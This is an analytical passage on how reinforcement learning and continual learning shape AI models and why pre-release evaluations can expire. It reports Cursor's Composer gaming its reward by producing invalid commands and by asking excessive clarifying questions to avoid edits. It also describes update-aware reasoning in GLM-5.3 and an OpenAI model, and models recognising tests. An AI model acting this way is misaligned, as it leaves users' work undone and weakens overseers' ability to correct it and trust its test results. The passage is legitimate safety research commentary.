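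Jackson, Trapani and colleagues also report two ways in which Composer exploited its reward. In one case, the exploit involved the commands Composer writes to use tools, which must follow a set format. The developers originally discarded any example with an invalid command. The model began to produce invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, and so avoided a negative reward. They fixed this by counting such examples as failures.

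The model could acquire this habit without any example that rewarded it. Suppose it succeeds at a type of task 20% of the time, with a reward of 1 for success and −1 for failure. Attempts then earn −0.6 on average, so the simplest policy-gradient method makes them less likely. Because probabilities add up to 1, the alternatives, including the invalid commands, become more likely. Discarding an example affects the update as a reward of zero would, and zero is better than −0.6. The developers had changed the objective by filtering the data, without changing the reward formula.

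In the other exploit, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Part of the reward depended on the quality of its edits, so it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Cursor wants Composer to ask for clarification when a request is ambiguous, but the reward didn't discourage asking too many questions. The share of responses with edits fell until the developers noticed and changed the reward.

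In both cases, the model avoided a penalty by not doing the task. Composer may have learned a general aim of avoiding penalties, or it may have learned two unrelated habits. To distinguish these, the developers could have closed off one exploit and then given the model an unfamiliar task with a different way to avoid being scored. A model with the general aim would probably find the new exploit without further training, while a model with two narrow habits would need that training to learn it. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write that Composer "figured out" the first exploit, but the updates would have reinforced the behaviour whether or not the model understood why it worked.

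They are fairly optimistic about such exploits. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users notice that their work isn't done, so each exploit serves as a bug report. This seems right for failures that users can see and dislike. It is less convincing for the GPT-4o update, since the people who tried it gave it good ratings. According to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, the company also discovered the excessive questions through its own monitoring rather than through complaints.

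The implicit regulariser probably did not cause these exploits. Cursor trains on large batches of fresh data, and both the batch size and the fresh data should make disagreement between batches matter less. The rewards and the filtering explain the exploits well enough on their own.

### Models that reason about their own training

A model could also affect how training changes it by considering those changes when it chooses how to act. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, found signs of this while reading transcripts at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for scheming. GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, occasionally reasoned that a bad action now might be reinforced and become more common later. When deciding what to do, it sometimes took into account what kind of agent it wanted to be in future. The tasks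 didn't mention training or future models.

Højmark and Newman call this *update-aware reasoning*. A deceptively aligned model would need it to prevent training from changing its goal. In their examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to believe it was protecting the goals its developers wanted, but the same reasoning could protect goals they didn't want.

Højmark and Newman observed this reasoning in tests of a finished model, so it is not evidence that GLM-5.3 had ever protected a goal from an actual update. Their best guess is that it grew out of *metagaming*, or thinking about how a task will be graded, and out of reward-seeking during reinforcement learning. TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that Z.ai attributes its gains to later training. If GLM-5.2 showed less of this reasoning on the same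 tasks, the later training would be the likely cause.

There is better evidence that reinforcement learning can encourage metagaming. Apollo Research found that reasoning about being in training or in a test increased during reinforcement learning in OpenAI's o3 and newer models. OpenAI describes how this reasoning can go wrong when a model recognises a test of whether it refuses dangerous instructions but concludes that the test rewards obedience. Some of the reasoning became so elaborate that researchers couldn't tell whether the model thought it was in training.

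OpenAI has since seen update-aware reasoning during reinforcement learning itself, where the updates are real. *Update-aware reasoning in an internal OpenAI model* (2026) describes cases in which the model avoided behaviour that training might reinforce, added warnings with training in mind, or asked for its output to be left out of training, or even for a negative reward. In other cases the model considered what training might reinforce and went ahead anyway, so the reasoning doesn't always change the action.

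It is hard to tell from a single episode whether a model is protecting a goal. Suppose a model in training has to choose between the answer it believes and the one it thinks the grader expects. It gives the expected answer, reasoning that this will prevent training from making it less honest.

A model optimising only for reward would have given the same answer, so the choice alone can't show that the model was protecting its honesty. A better test would use a case where protecting honesty and earning the reward required different answers. Researchers could also delete the thought about training from the transcript, generate many continuations from that point, and see whether the model's choices changed.

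Even a model that tried to protect its honesty this way might fail. The update could make it more willing to give answers it doesn't believe, much as Carlsmith's activist could become hardened to suffering by working at the factory farm. Testing this would require measuring honesty before and after many such episodes, and comparing the result with training on similar tasks where the expected answer was also the true one.

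Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a method that might help with these comparisons by measuring how much different training pressures contribute to a trait becoming more common during reinforcement learning. Apollo Research has tested the method on several training set-ups and hopes such measurements will settle arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative.

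### Why evaluations expire

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that evaluating a model before release works because companies normally freeze its weights before testing, so users get the model that was tested. If a model keeps learning from its users, the test results describe a version that nobody is using any more. In the talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Stephanie Chan makes the same point about alignment methods, many of which assume a single, fixed base model. Chan connects the problem with catastrophic forgetting and with the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's picture of beliefs as a web, in which changing one belief can require changes to others. On that view, a model that learns a new fact in use might also revise beliefs that its developers never meant to change.

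The Oxford Martin post describes three hypothetical ways a coding assistant could change after passing its tests. Two resemble things that developers or evaluators have seen.

| Expected change | Closest observation | Important difference |
|---|---|---|
| Learns to exploit software flaws from security researchers who use it | None in the cases above | |
| Refuses less often because users are happier when it complies | User feedback seems to have made GPT-4o more sycophantic | One planned update, and OpenAI did not report a fall in refusals |
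| Learns to recognise tests and behaves more cautiously in them | Composer reportedly acts differently in simulated environments | Cursor's simulations are for training, and the model tries to exploit them |

The same post, from January 2026, says that continual learning at scale has not reached the most advanced models and is probably still some way off. Composer is an intermediate case because each version is fixed while people use it, but Cursor may replace it after only five hours. Cursor tests each version before release, but if an outside evaluator needed two weeks to test one, Cursor could have released 67 newer versions by the time the test was finished.

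Frequent testing can also miss a slow change. Suppose a model refuses 99% of harmful requests, and each update lowers this by 0.1 percentage points. If the developer compares each version only with the previous one, a test with 1,000 requests can't distinguish the change from chance. After 100 updates, or about three weeks at Composer's fastest pace, the model refuses only 89%. Comparing it with the original version would have revealed the decline much earlier. The Oxford Martin post therefore suggests limiting how far a deployed model may move from the version that evaluators tested, and evaluating it again whenever it moves too far.

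Such a limit requires a measure of distance between models, and the obvious measures can mislead. Two models can have very different weights and behave identically, or give the same answers to every test prompt and pursue different goals in other situations. Another problem is that continuous tests can become part of what the model learns from.

The Oxford Martin post proposes checking whether the internal mechanisms behind a behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, survive each update. Changes in these mechanisms could give earlier warning than changes in behaviour, and checking them might take fewer resources than testing a huge number of prompts. But current methods for finding such mechanisms assume the model stays the same, and nobody has a mature way to follow them through millions of updates.

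Release-time tests can miss failures even when the weights don't change. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the tests had missed, and the company paused access. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long sessions, and that training them to remember made them stay aligned for longer. At least some of the failures may therefore have come from forgotten instructions rather than a change of goal. The company also added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it, a safeguard that doesn't depend on earlier tests still being valid.

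There are good reasons to let some systems keep learning despite these problems. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi argue that the world changes in ways no training phase can anticipate, and so does what people want from a system. A frozen model then gets gradually worse until somebody retrains it. Their main example besides Tab is Lyft, which in 2021 began matching drivers with passengers using reinforcement learning that updates during use. Each match moves a driver and so changes which matches are possible next. Before the full launch, Lyft ran many *switchback* experiments, which alternate between the old and new systems over time in the same place. These experiments test the learning system together with its effects on its surroundings, which a test of frozen weights can't do. But they measure results such as completed rides, and a system could score well on those while learning an aim that matters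 only in conditions the experiments never included.
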